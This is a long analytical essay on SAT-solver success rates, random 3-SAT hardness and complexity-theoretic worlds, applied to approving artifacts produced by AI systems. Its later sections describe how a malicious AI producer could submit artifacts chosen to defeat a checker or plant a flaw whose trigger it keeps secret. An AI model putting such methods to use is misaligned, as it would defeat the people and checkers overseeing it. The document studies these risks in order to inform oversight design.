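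An earlier experiment, described in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020), compared new solvers on old computers with old solvers on new ones. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The best modern solver solved 106 on a computer from 1999, and the best old solver solved 93 on one from 2019. Biere and colleagues called the experiment "bogus", partly because some of the old solvers had returned wrong answers. For example, zChaff reported after a tenth of a second that an unsatisfiable formula was satisfiable. They argue that correcting these errors would make the modern solvers look even better.

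### The latest competitions

The main track of the 2025 SAT Competition used 400 problems. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists 169 of these as satisfiable, 169 as unsatisfiable and 62 as unknown. The winner solved 327. The best solver on unsatisfiable formulas refuted 161, and each counted only if a separate program had verified the proof. Checking a proof took roughly as long as finding it.

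The 95% refutation rate (161 of 169) covers only practical formulas known to be unsatisfiable, and people know that a formula is unsatisfiable mainly because some solver has already refuted it or because they built it that way. The formulas that nobody can refute are among the 62 unknowns. If all 62 were unsatisfiable, the rate would be about 70%. The true rate is between these two figures, and at least four of the unknowns must have been satisfiable, since the winner found satisfying assignments for 173 formulas.

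The July 2026 results give a sense of what more computing power can buy. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that competed, gives these totals:

| Track | Processor cores | Seconds per problem | Problems the winner solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 | 301 |

The cloud entry had five times as much processor time per problem as the parallel entry and solved one more problem. Some of that extra time is wasted because cores duplicate one another's work, but the unsolved problems don't seem to have needed only a little more time. These totals can't be compared with those from 2025 because the problems were different. The success rate can't be calculated from the totals either, because the rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allowed between 300 and 600 problems.

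The group also entered a version of its solver that checks proofs as it runs, and this version performed significantly worse overall. An approver who requires that level of assurance should therefore expect more timeouts than in the headline results.

Hardware model checking is harder than refuting one formula, because the tool tries to prove that a circuit never reaches a forbidden state in a run of any length. In one track of the 2024 Hardware Model Checking Competition, the best tool settled 200 of 321 problems, finding a flaw in 102 and proving 98 sound (HWMCC 2024). Another tool, nuXmv, found flaws in 45 and proved 88 sound. BtorMC found flaws in 96 but proved only 25 sound, so a tool can be excellent at rejecting bad circuits and still be of little use for approving good ones.

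A model checker can be competitive even when it has to give evidence for its answers. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, compared rIC3, the winner among tools that produce certificates, with ABC, a leading tool that does not. rIC3 did better even when they included the time needed to check its certificates.

### Who chooses the benchmarks

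None of these success rates applies directly to the everyday work of verification engineers. People submit formulas they think are worth submitting, and competition organisers choose among them, which can make the success rates higher than in ordinary practice. The rates also leave out designs that a team gave up on verifying before it had a formula, and formulas that a team kept secret.

Selection can also favour hard problems, because a competition can't rank solvers if they all succeed. PB Competition's *Benchmarks selection* explains that the organisers of a 2026 contest for a related kind of solver limited the number of easy problems after many were solved very quickly the year before. Researchers also submit formulas because they are hard. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) contributed formulas from checking a model checker's certificates, including some that MiniSat could not solve in ten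 hours.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tried SATLIB, an older public collection, for their time-leap experiment, but rejected it as too easy after a modern solver settled 43,892 of its formulas and ran out of time on only 15. The choice of collection can greatly change the success rate, from nearly 100% on SATLIB to the 71% in the SAT Museum's table. SATLIB contains many random and handcrafted formulas, so its rate isn't a success rate for industrial problems.

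Engineers also change the problems before anyone counts them. Lipton passes on a suggestion from Suresh Venkatasubramanian that a hardware designer may keep refining a design until the solver can verify it, in a kind of natural selection. On this account, the surviving designs are easy because people discarded or rewrote the others, so the record reflects final designs much more than first drafts.

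That is a serious confounder for a theorist trying to explain why solvers succeed. It is less of a problem for an approver, who can also send a design back. If engineers can usually find a checkable version of what they want with a tolerable amount of effort, the approver can ask the producer to do the same. The record doesn't show how much effort this takes, because it leaves out the abandoned versions and the hours spent on them.

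### Failures without warning

A solver that fails on a known class of problems is easier to work with than one that fails unpredictably. Beame said he would treat Clarke's claim with some skepticism, because solvers sometimes fail and nobody understands why. A formula's size is a poor guide to how hard it will be to solve. In *NP-Complete isn't (always) Hard*, Wayne tried one solver on two problems from the 2019 competition. It solved a car-factory scheduling problem with 48,491 variables in 25 seconds. The other problem had only 1,019 variables, but the solver was still running after a night. Only 4 of the 55 solvers in the competition had solved it within the time limit.

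Wayne thinks the small problem encodes the factoring of an integer. That would fit with a report by Fichte and colleagues that solvers still do poorly on certain cryptographic and random formulas. Lipton points out that the circuit for AES, a standard cipher, is highly structured, yet solvers don't seem to break it. So a structured, human-made design is not enough to make a formula easy. Someone who holds that practical instances are easy can answer that cryptographers design their ciphers to resist this kind of search, while processor designers have no such aim.

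That answer makes the view depend on the designer's aims. Malik and Zhang had already included this condition when they referred to the "non-adversarial nature" of practical instances. They also thought it too optimistic to call SAT tamed, because it was unclear whether solvers could handle the scale and nature of instances from new domains. The SAT Museum's problems date from 2022 or earlier, before AI systems wrote much of the world's code.

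## The view that hard instances are ordinary: random unsatisfiable formulas

People who think hard instances are ordinary argue that an approver may meet hard formulas outside ciphers and the constructions theorists built to defeat solvers, because producing them takes no ingenuity. With the right settings, a program of a few lines that picks clauses at random will almost always produce an unsatisfiable formula that no known method can refute in a feasible time.

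### The easy-hard-easy curve

Each clause of a *random 3-SAT* formula contains three different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability 1/2. A formula with n variables and m clauses has clause density Δ = m/n.

For a while, random formulas had a reputation for being easy, because several popular ways of generating them rarely produced a hard one. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor's *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991) helped change this. It found that in several NP-complete problems, including graph colouring, the hard instances clustered around a critical value of some simple parameter.

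For 3-SAT, that parameter is the clause density. In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992), Mitchell, Selman and Levesque ran the older branching method, without learned clauses, on random formulas with up to 50 variables. At low densities it soon found a satisfying assignment, because there were few constraints to violate. At high densities it ran into contradictions after a few guesses. The median work peaked near 4.3 clauses per variable, where about half of the formulas were satisfiable. Later studies of larger formulas put the crossover from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at about 4.26 or 4.27.

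Formulas on the high-density side of the curve are easy only compared with those at the peak. Beame, Karp, Pitassi and Saks later proved that a simple branching algorithm takes about 2^(cn/Δ) steps on random 3-SAT formulas of density Δ, for some constant c. Doubling the density halves the exponent, but at any fixed density the time grows exponentially with n.

### Counting satisfying assignments

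A short calculation shows that most dense random formulas are unsatisfiable. Fix one assignment. A random clause fails under it only if all three literals are false, which has probability 1/8, so the assignment satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of satisfying ones is

2^n (7/8)^m = (2 × (7/8)^Δ)^n.

The quantity in the last bracket is below 1 when Δ > ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19. The probability that a formula is satisfiable is at most the expected number of satisfying assignments, so above density 5.19 that probability shrinks exponentially as n grows.

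A random formula with 100 variables and density 6 has 600 clauses. The expected number of satisfying assignments is 2^100 × (7/8)^600, or about 0.00002, so at most about one such formula in 49,000 is satisfiable.

The expected count can mislead, because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions can raise the average. With 1,000 variables and density 5, the expected number of satisfying assignments is more than 100 billion, yet almost every such formula has none. The transition happens at a density lower than 5.19, and mathematicians spent decades trying to locate it.

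Chvátal and Reed conjectured in 1992 that, for each clause length, there is a fixed threshold density below which almost all large random formulas are satisfiable and above which almost all are unsatisfiable. Friedgut proved that the transition is sharp, but his result allowed the threshold to keep changing as the number of variables grew. Carenini ruled this out in 2026. OpenAI published another proof shortly afterwards, which Gamarnik (2026) rewrote in a more readable form in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*.

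For 3-SAT, physicists had predicted a threshold of about 4.267. Earlier work had lowered the upper bound from 5.191, which comes from the count above, to 4.4898. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, lowered it to 4.268 with a proof formalised in Lean. A month later, Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, lowered it to 4.26678429403, which matches the prediction to every digit physicists usually quote. Analyses of algorithms that find satisfying assignments had given a lower bound of 3.52. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, gave an exact but complicated formula for the threshold, but it is still open whether its value for 3-SAT equals the physicists' number.

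Panchenko also proved that formulas above the threshold are typically far from satisfiable. At any fixed density above it, there is a constant ε > 0 such that, in almost every large formula, every assignment violates at least εn clauses.

### Approving on the odds

We therefore know that nearly all random formulas of density 6 are unsatisfiable, but we can't use the count to certify that any particular one is. The count is an average over all the formulas the procedure could have produced, so it is the same for the rare satisfiable formula as for the others.

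For this reason, researchers require a refutation algorithm to answer "unsatisfiable" on most random formulas and never on a satisfiable one. It may give up on some formulas. Yu (2026) notes in *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* that an algorithm that always answered "unsatisfiable" would be "cheating", even though it would almost always be right.

An approver doesn't need to assume that a random formula with 100 variables is unsatisfiable, because a modern solver refutes such a formula in a fraction of a second. With 10,000 variables and density 6, no known method could refute the formula in a feasible time, but the expected number of satisfying assignments is below 10^−469. A hardware fault during a solver's run is vastly more likely than any satisfying assignment existing, so an approver who knew that fair coin tosses had produced the formula would be right to treat it as unsatisfiable.

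That confidence depends on knowing where the formula came from. Someone can produce a satisfiable formula of the same density by choosing a secret assignment first and discarding every random clause that it violates. In the clauses that remain, each literal is true under the secret assignment with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2. Basu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^{k/2} Threshold* that a majority vote over each variable's signs then reveals the assignment if there are enough clauses. Choosing the clauses more carefully removes this bias.

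Approving AI outputs on a track record is a similar bet. If an audit of 49,000 programs from one producer found one flawed program, that would be evidence about the next program, provided it came from the same producer and a similar task. At that rate, an approver who accepted a million programs would let through about 20 flawed ones without knowing which. That may be tolerable for programs whose failures do little harm and are easy to reverse. But a track record is a poor basis for approving a program when one flaw could be disastrous. A new round of training could also make the old rate irrelevant.

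### Why the resolution proofs are long

Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that these formulas usually have no short resolution refutation for a better search method to find. For random 3-SAT at density 6, for example, there is a constant ε > 0 such that almost every large formula is unsatisfiable and has no resolution refutation with fewer than (1 + ε)^n clauses. In 1999 Ben-Sasson and Wigderson gave a simpler proof that makes clear why these formulas are hard.

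The argument depends on *expansion*, which means that every small enough group of clauses contains many different variables. Riazanov, Sofronova and colleagues define it in *Searching for Falsified Clause in Random (log n)-CNFs* (2025) by a maximum group size r and a minimum number of different variables per clause in the group. In a random 3-SAT formula of fixed density, r can almost always be some small fraction of n when the minimum is 1.6 variables per clause. This is because there are so many variables that the clauses in a small group rarely keep repeating the same ones.

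Ten clauses that mention at least 16 variables have 30 places for them. If u of the 16 variables appear once and the rest appear at least twice, then u + 2(16 − u) ≤ 30, so u is at least 2. Similarly, any group of s ≤ r clauses has at least 0.2s variables that appear in only one of its clauses.

Expansion also means that any group of up to r clauses is satisfiable. There are enough variables to give each clause one of its own, which can then be set to satisfy that clause. So deriving a contradiction requires more than r of the original clauses.

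For each clause C in a refutation, let μ(C) be the smallest number of original clauses that together imply C. An original clause has μ = 1, and the empty clause has μ > r. When we resolve two clauses, the μ of the new clause is at most the sum of their μ values, so two clauses with μ at most r/2 can't produce one with μ above r. The refutation must therefore contain a clause with μ between r/2 and r.

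This clause must be long. Let G be a smallest group of original clauses that implies C, and let x be a variable that appears in only one clause, g, of G. Suppose C does not contain x. Since G is as small as possible, the other clauses of G don't imply C, so some assignment satisfies all of them and makes C false. It must also make g false, because G implies C. Flipping x makes g true without affecting C or the rest of G, because x appears in neither. All of G now holds while C is false, which is impossible. So C contains every variable that appears in only one clause of G, and it has at least 0.2 × r/2 = r/10 literals.

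The *width* of a refutation is the number of literals in its longest clause. Since r is a fixed fraction of n, the width of every refutation grows at least in proportion to n.

Ben-Sasson and Wigderson completed the argument by showing how to turn a short refutation into a narrow one. Suppose a refutation has S clauses, and call a clause wide if it has at least d literals. There are 2n literals, so some literal appears in at least a fraction d/2n of the wide clauses. Setting that literal to true satisfies those clauses, so we can delete them. After about (2n/d) ln S steps, no wide clauses remain, and rebuilding a refutation of the original formula adds about one literal of width per step. With the best choice of d, the final width is at most 3 + c√(n ln S) for a constant c. If the width must be at least βn for some β > 0, then ln S must be at least about (β/c)²n, so the number of clauses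 grows exponentially with n.

Plain CDCL is therefore slow on these formulas too, because its runs contain resolution refutations. The theorem doesn't give the size at which the formulas become impractical, but experiments give an idea. In 1997 Selman, Kautz and McAllester challenged researchers to prove a hard random 3-SAT formula with 700 variables unsatisfiable, and a solver by Dubois and Dequen reached that size in 2001. Solvers of that period were handling industrial formulas many times larger.

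An approver could switch to a proof system stronger than resolution. Riazanov and colleagues describe random formulas as candidates for being hard in every proof system, but proofs of this are still far off. *Self-Referential K-SAT and the Finite Analogue of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) uses expansion to obtain exponential lower bounds for several algebraic systems in a related model, but these bounds do not extend to Frege systems, which resemble ordinary textbook logic. Researchers have lower bounds for cutting planes, a system that reasons with linear inequalities, on random formulas whose clauses get longer as n grows. The case of fixed clause length was still open in *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (2026). *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (October 2026) also covers only formulas with growing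 clauses. So a stronger system might still have short proofs for random 3-SAT formulas.

### Feige's hypothesis and the density gap

Resolution lower bounds do not cover every algorithm. In 2002 Uriel Feige proposed a hypothesis that does. In the form given by Chan and Xu (2026), in *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density*, it is:

For every ε > 0 and every sufficiently large constant Δ, no polynomial-time algorithm can certify, for most random 3-SAT formulas with n variables and Δn clauses, that every assignment violates at least a fraction ε of the clauses.

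At large densities, almost every formula is so far from satisfiable that every assignment violates close to one clause in eight, about as many as a random assignment does. The algorithm has to certify much less than this, but under Feige's hypothesis, no fast algorithm can certify that even a tiny fraction of those violations must occur.

Nobody has proved the hypothesis, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP. The refutation of ETH does not affect it, because the new algorithms take far more than polynomial time. Dias and Lima also showed why those algorithms are poorly suited to random formulas. If you split the variables of a sufficiently dense random formula into two parts, each with at least a third of them, then at least a third of the clauses will almost always contain variables from both. OpenAI's method has to break the formula into independent parts, but these clauses connect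 the two sides of every roughly even split.

The known polynomial-time methods need a density of about √n, for a structural reason. Suppose an assignment makes an odd number of literals true in every clause. Then either all three are true, or only the first, second or third is. If these four cases are equally common, each literal is true half the time, and the truth of one literal in a clause gives no information about the truth of another. The pattern appears only when you look at all three together, so a method based on statistics about pairs can't rule out such an assignment.

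More clauses make the triples easier to analyze. With about n^(3/2) clauses, about n² pairs of clauses share a variable. If both clauses in a pair have an odd number of true literals, cancelling the shared variable gives a condition that fixes whether the number of true literals among the other four is odd or even. These conditions can be entered in a matrix whose rows and columns are pairs of variables, and the matrix's eigenvalues limit how many conditions any assignment can meet. About n² conditions are enough for this, up to logarithmic factors.

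An algorithm needs fewer clauses if it has more time. In the best known trade-off, described by Basu and colleagues, an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes n^O(ℓ) steps needs about n × √(n/ℓ) clauses, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million variables and ℓ = 1,000, the requirement falls from about 1,000 clauses per variable to about 32, but the number of steps rises to about 10^6,000. Researchers conjecture that this trade-off is the best possible. They have proved it for restricted classes of algorithm, above all the sum-of-squares method, but *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* cautions that such results are only evidence about polynomial-time algorithms in general, not a lower bound for them.

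The table shows what is known at each density. The figures for a million variables leave out constant factors.

| Clauses per variable | With a million variables | Random 3-SAT formulas at this density |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | about 4.27 | Almost all unsatisfiable |
| A large constant | 100, for example | Resolution refutations exponentially long; no polynomial-time refutation known |
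| n^(2/5) | about 250 | Short certificates exist; no fast way to find them known |
| n^(1/2) | about 1,000 | Polynomial-time refutation |

Other constraints show the same kind of gap. Yu studied random constraints on the order of items, such as those in a scheduling problem. He found a wide range of densities where, in almost every instance, no ordering comes close to meeting all the constraints, but the known fast algorithms can't certify this.

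In October 2026 Chan and Xu disproved the quantum analogue of Feige's hypothesis by giving an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm that refutes random quantum 3-SAT instances at constant density. Each clause in quantum 3-SAT acts on three quantum bits and forbids a random direction in an eight-dimensional space, whereas a classical clause forbids one of eight assignments. Chan and Xu showed that when two clauses share one quantum bit, a state in which every pair of bits looks random can't satisfy both clauses well, except in special cases. The argument works because quantum constraints, unlike classical clauses, need not commute. The result shows that a plausible hardness assumption can fail, but it gives no obvious way to attack the classical hypothesis.

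### Certificates that exist but are hard to find

Feige, Kim and Ofek proved in 2006 that almost every random 3-SAT formula with density between n^(2/5) and n^(1/2) has a short certificate of unsatisfiability that can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one.

The certificate starts by assuming that a satisfying assignment exists. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the fractions of clauses with one, two and three true literals, so that p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1. The signs are random, so any assignment makes about half of all the literals true, which gives p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ ≈ 3/2. Statistics about pairs show that under any assignment, at least about a quarter of the clauses have three literals with the same truth value. No clause has three false literals, so p₃ is at least about 1/4. The only solution is p₁ ≈ 3/4, p₂ ≈ 0 and p₃ ≈ 1/4. Nearly every clause must therefore have an odd number of true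 literals, a pattern that statistics about pairs can't rule out.

The rest of the certificate shows that this pattern is impossible. If a clause has an odd number of true literals, its signs determine whether the sum of its three variables is odd or even. Suppose four clauses contain the variables {a, b, c}, {a, d, e}, {b, d, f} and {c, e, f}. Each variable appears twice, so the four sums must add up to an even number. About half the time, the signs require an odd total, and then at least one of the four clauses has an even number of true literals. A long list of such contradictory groups, with no clause in too many of them, forces more exceptions than p₂ ≈ 0 allows, so the formula has no satisfying assignment.

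A computer can quickly calculate the limits on p₁, p₂ and p₃ and check a list of groups. According to *Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013), finding the groups is the only step that lacks a fast algorithm. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, easily finds one contradiction among the odd-or-even conditions, but that contradiction may involve a large share of the clauses. It shows only that at least one of those clauses is an exception, which doesn't rule out the assignment because it is allowed a few.

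Proof length here also depends on the proof system. Resolution refutations are still exponentially long at these densities, but *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas* (2011) turned the certificates into polynomial-length proofs in a proof system that can reason about counting. *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013) argues, using non-rigorous methods from physics, that the certificates exist at any constant density above 19, though they should be very difficult to construct there. If that is right, many formulas that look hopeless to an approver have short proofs that nobody can find.

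### Engineered artifacts are not random

The obvious objection is that nobody submits random clauses for approval. A circuit or program has modules, repeated parts and local connections.

The objection is right that the theorems do not carry over directly. The proof that refutations must be long requires every small group of clauses to mention at least 1.6 variables per clause, or a similar condition. The four clauses that describe the voting function from earlier mention only four variables, s, a, b and y, so they have one variable per clause. An AND gate gives three clauses on three variables. Formulas from circuits contain many small groups like these, while random formulas contain hardly any. Hard formulas are also "ordinary" in the sense that they are typical of a simple random distribution, but that doesn't make them typical of what approvers receive.

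But the lower bound comes from expansion, and randomness is just an easy way to get it. A deliberately built formula with the same property needs equally long refutations, and designers sometimes want something similar. In a good cipher, for instance, every output bit depends on every input bit in a complicated way. Random formulas therefore show that hard instances don't have to be contrived, but not how often useful artifacts have such widespread dependencies.

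The lower bounds also apply only to sound artifacts, and random formulas give little reason to fear hidden flaws. Below the threshold, where random formulas have satisfying assignments, heuristics are surprisingly good at finding them. In 2002 Mézard, Parisi and Zecchina introduced survey propagation, a method that could solve random 3-SAT formulas with a million variables at densities close to the threshold. Far above the threshold, satisfying assignments almost never occur by chance, so if a formula there has one, someone probably chose the clauses to make it satisfiable.

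## The view that the producer chooses the instance

Success rates on industrial designs and theorems about random formulas both describe instances from a fixed source. An AI system may not be a fixed source, because what it submits can depend on the checker. People who hold this view therefore expect evidence about typical instances to become unreliable once a capable producer chooses what the approver sees.

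Selection alone can greatly increase the risk of a timeout. Suppose a checker settles 99.9% of the artifacts from some source and times out on the rest. If the producer submits one at random, the risk of a timeout is 0.1%. If it makes 1,000 artifacts and submits one that times out if any do, the risk is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 5,000 artifacts, it is above 99%. The 99.9% success rate is still correct for the source, but it no longer predicts whether the checker will settle the artifact that the approver receives.

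### Generating and verifying

Checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. Anyone can write a program that halts, for example, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts. But many people expect checking to be easier, which makes it seem safe to delegate work to AI systems. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth traced this intuition to NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

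Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the intuition comes from everyday life. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one. In the same way, he would send back a program if he couldn't tell whether it halted.

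Wentworth answered that borderline cases were only part of the problem. He argued that verification becomes hard when there is an adversary, because "the verifier must work for any input" and the adversary looks for cases that will fool both the verifier and the person relying on it. He said that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake.

"Any input" can mean any input to the artifact or any artifact given to the checker. Approving an artifact means making a claim about all of its inputs, regardless of who made it. If an adversary made it, the checker must also handle every artifact the adversary could submit. Industrial experience provides a lot of evidence about the first requirement but very little about the second.

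Christiano agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole. But it is usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, and he expected AI systems to help people find these holes. Another commenter objected that a helper who keeps pointing out problems never gives you reason to believe none are left.

Programmers have long tried to hide flaws from reviewers, and the Underhanded C Contest makes a competition of it. Christiano looked at some of its results and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth thought the lack of harder examples was weak evidence that they are rare, since people would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise, and settling disputes about software by having someone carry out the attack.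 That would measure how hard a flaw is to confirm, but an approver's main difficulty may be finding it.

### A procedure that finds a checker's mistakes

If P ≠ NP, every fast SAT checker fails on some formulas, but a producer could not exploit this if those formulas were too hard to find. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, proved that finding them is easy, at least in the sense of polynomial time:

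If P ≠ NP, then for every polynomial-time SAT checker B there is a polynomial-time procedure that takes a size n and outputs at most three formulas. For infinitely many n, B is wrong about at least one of them.

The procedure uses B to search for B's mistakes. It first turns B into an algorithm, S, that looks for a satisfying assignment. S runs B on a formula F to check whether F is satisfiable. If B outputs yes, S sets the first variable to 0 and then to 1, runs B on both simplified formulas, and continues with one that B labels satisfiable.

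F is satisfiable exactly when at least one of its two simplified versions is. So if B calls F satisfiable and both versions unsatisfiable, at least one of those three answers is wrong, and the procedure can output the three formulas. If S reaches a complete assignment, it checks whether the assignment works. If it doesn't, B has called a formula satisfiable whose variables were all filled in and which had evaluated to false.

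S therefore never reports a satisfying assignment that doesn't work. But if P ≠ NP, it can't find one for every satisfiable formula, so for infinitely many n this statement is true:

There is a satisfiable formula of size n for which S finds no satisfying assignment.

The statement has a short certificate, which is such a formula together with an assignment that satisfies it. Anyone can check the assignment and then run S on the formula to confirm that S fails. The statement is therefore in NP, so the procedure can translate it into a formula, Φ, that is satisfiable exactly when the statement is true. The procedure then runs S on Φ.

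| Result of running S on Φ | Where B is wrong |
|---|---|
| Three formulas with inconsistent answers, or one false formula that B called satisfiable | On at least one of the formulas returned |
| B calls Φ unsatisfiable | On Φ, which is satisfiable |
| A satisfying assignment for Φ | The assignment contains a smaller satisfiable formula G on which S fails |

In the last case, the procedure runs S on G. S can't succeed, so either S returns formulas that include a mistake, or B calls G unsatisfiable, which is a mistake.

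If P = NP, a flawed B's mistakes are also easy to find, because a correct polynomial-time solver can search for a formula on which it and B disagree. For the case P ≠ NP, Gutfreund and colleagues also turned their procedure into a random source of formulas. For infinitely many formula sizes, B is wrong at least one time in six on formulas drawn from this source.

Gutfreund and colleagues showed that unless NP is easy in the worst case, no fast solver does well on every source of formulas that a fast program could imitate. They called the imaginary world where such a solver exists "Super-Heuristica". Their result bears on the view that practical instances are easy. If P ≠ NP, a fast solver's good record holds only for particular sources, so it may not carry over to a new producer, which is a new source.

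### What the theorem leaves open

A guarantee that the procedure works at infinitely many sizes is weak, because those sizes could be extremely far apart and the first could be larger than any computer can store. The theorem doesn't show that any solver in use today has a findable failure at a size an approver would meet.

The procedure also needs much more time than the checker. If B takes n^a steps, the procedure's time limit is n^(d·a²) for some constant d. For example, if B takes n² steps and n is 10,000, one check takes 100 million steps. If a formula of that size has 500 variables, S may call B about a thousand times, for a total of 10^11 steps. Φ has to describe that whole computation, so it is at least roughly 10^11 symbols long. A single run of B on Φ then takes about 10^22 steps, and S may need a great many runs.

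Real solvers rarely give wrong answers, but they do time out. To apply the theorem to a solver with a deadline, we have to count a timeout as "unsatisfiable" if the approver then accepts the artifact, and as "satisfiable" if the approver rejects it. The theorem applies to both policies, but only accepting after a timeout lets a flawed artifact through.

### Making a hard instance and knowing its solution

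The procedure may output three formulas without identifying which one B is wrong about. But a producer that wants a program to fail at a chosen moment needs a satisfiable formula and its satisfying assignment, because the assignment gives the input that makes the program fail.

Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) explained the difference with a story about a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss. Grouse has to set a problem that Gauss can't solve and then show the class the solution. Whether he can depends on which of five possible worlds he lives in. *One-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs, exist only in the last two.

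| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as strong | Gauss solves anything he sets |
| Heuristica | NP has hard instances, but every efficient source produces mostly easy ones | Find a hard problem only with great effort |
| Pessiland | Some efficient sources produce mostly hard instances, but there are no one-way functions | Set hard problems that he can't solve either |
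| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Set a hard problem and reveal the solution |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | The same as in Minicrypt |

We can replace Grouse with three kinds of AI producer. An honest one tries to make sound artifacts, a careless one submits artifacts without knowing whether they are sound, and a malicious one tries to include a flaw that it can trigger later. In Algorithmica, none of them could get a flawed artifact approved if the approver had a practical version of the fast algorithm.

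In Heuristica, honest and careless producers would seldom create hard instances, because ordinary ways of producing artifacts lead to instances that are easy on average. A malicious producer would have to search for a hard one. Impagliazzo imagines that Grouse might take a week to find a problem that Gauss couldn't solve in a day, and a year to find one that he couldn't solve in a month. An approver could cope if its computing budget grew with the producer's.

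That budget could grow quickly. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that each solution leads to the next problem. The total time then triples with each problem, growing almost 60,000-fold after ten. A long project in which an AI system builds each artifact on the last might follow this pattern, even if the system is honest.

An honest producer could also run into hard instances by optimising. Impagliazzo gives the example of finding the smallest circuit that computes a given function. In Heuristica, a checker may work well on most circuits, but the designer needs it to work on the smallest ones. Finding those seems to take exponential time, so the guarantee that efficient sources produce easy instances doesn't apply to them.

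In Pessiland, hard instances are easy to generate, but nobody can generate them together with their solutions. Suppose a program used random bits to produce a hard instance and its solution. Without one-way functions, a solver who knew the program could work backwards from the instance to random bits that produce it, run the program on those bits and read the solution. An approver who knew how a producer generated its artifacts could find a deliberate flaw in the same way.

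The careless producer is the main difficulty in Pessiland, since it could submit artifacts whose correctness neither it nor the approver can determine. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam review a result that makes this more troubling. If NP is hard on average, a fast algorithm can generate true statements whose certificates no fast algorithm can find. A program could therefore be certain to have a flaw even though nobody knew which input triggered it.

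Such a flaw is less dangerous than it sounds. If no fast algorithm can find an input that triggers it, everyday use is unlikely to trigger it, as long as a fast program could imitate everyday use. But a program that runs billions of times a day may eventually receive far more inputs than the checker had time to test.

In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, a malicious producer can pose a hard instance whose solution it already knows. It picks a secret x, computes y = f(x) with a one-way function f, and poses the problem of finding an input that f maps to y. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate for such a function. benwr (2026) cautions in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that basically no problems have been proved to be easy to pose and hard to solve in the way cryptography needs.

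### A producer with more time than the approver

Impagliazzo's worlds are about cryptography, where an ordinary user sets the problem and the person trying to solve it may devote far more resources to it. In approval, the producer sets the problem, and the imbalance could easily be reversed. The producer might be the result of an enormous training run, while the approver has an hour on one machine.

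That changes what a malicious producer needs. Gutfreund and colleagues had left open whether a procedure could output a satisfiable formula that a given solver fails to solve, together with a satisfying assignment. They called such a procedure a "dream-breaker". Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009) constructed one in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*, assuming only that P ≠ NP.

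The procedure gives the solver larger and larger formulas, each of which is satisfiable if the solver fails to solve a smaller satisfiable one. When the solver finds a satisfying assignment, that assignment contains a formula the solver fails to solve, along with its solution. If the solver finds no assignment even though it failed on a smaller formula, it has failed on the larger one too. Eventually the formulas are so large compared with the first one the solver failed on that the procedure has time to work out their solutions from the smaller ones.

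Bogdanov and colleagues then removed the need to target a particular solver. They showed that if even randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve SAT, then for any polynomial time limit, a producer with more time can generate formulas with known solutions that defeat every search algorithm within that limit. This doesn't require one-way functions, so it would be possible even in Pessiland. The guarantee again covers infinitely many sizes but not necessarily all, and an approver with more time than the producer could still solve the formulas.

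### Which world this is

Nobody knows which of the five worlds is ours, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) note in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. Even a weaker step than ruling out Heuristica is open. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) study the same question for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger family of problems that includes NP. The best result so far, by Hirahara, is that if all those problems are easy on average, they have worst-case algorithms that take 2^O(n/log n) steps, which is only slightly better than exponential.

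Most computer security assumes that we live in Cryptomania, where public-key cryptography is possible. Pimpale (2026) warns in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption. Even if public-key cryptography turned out to be impossible, the approver's problem could remain, because we could still be in Minicrypt, where a producer can make a hard instance and keep the solution.

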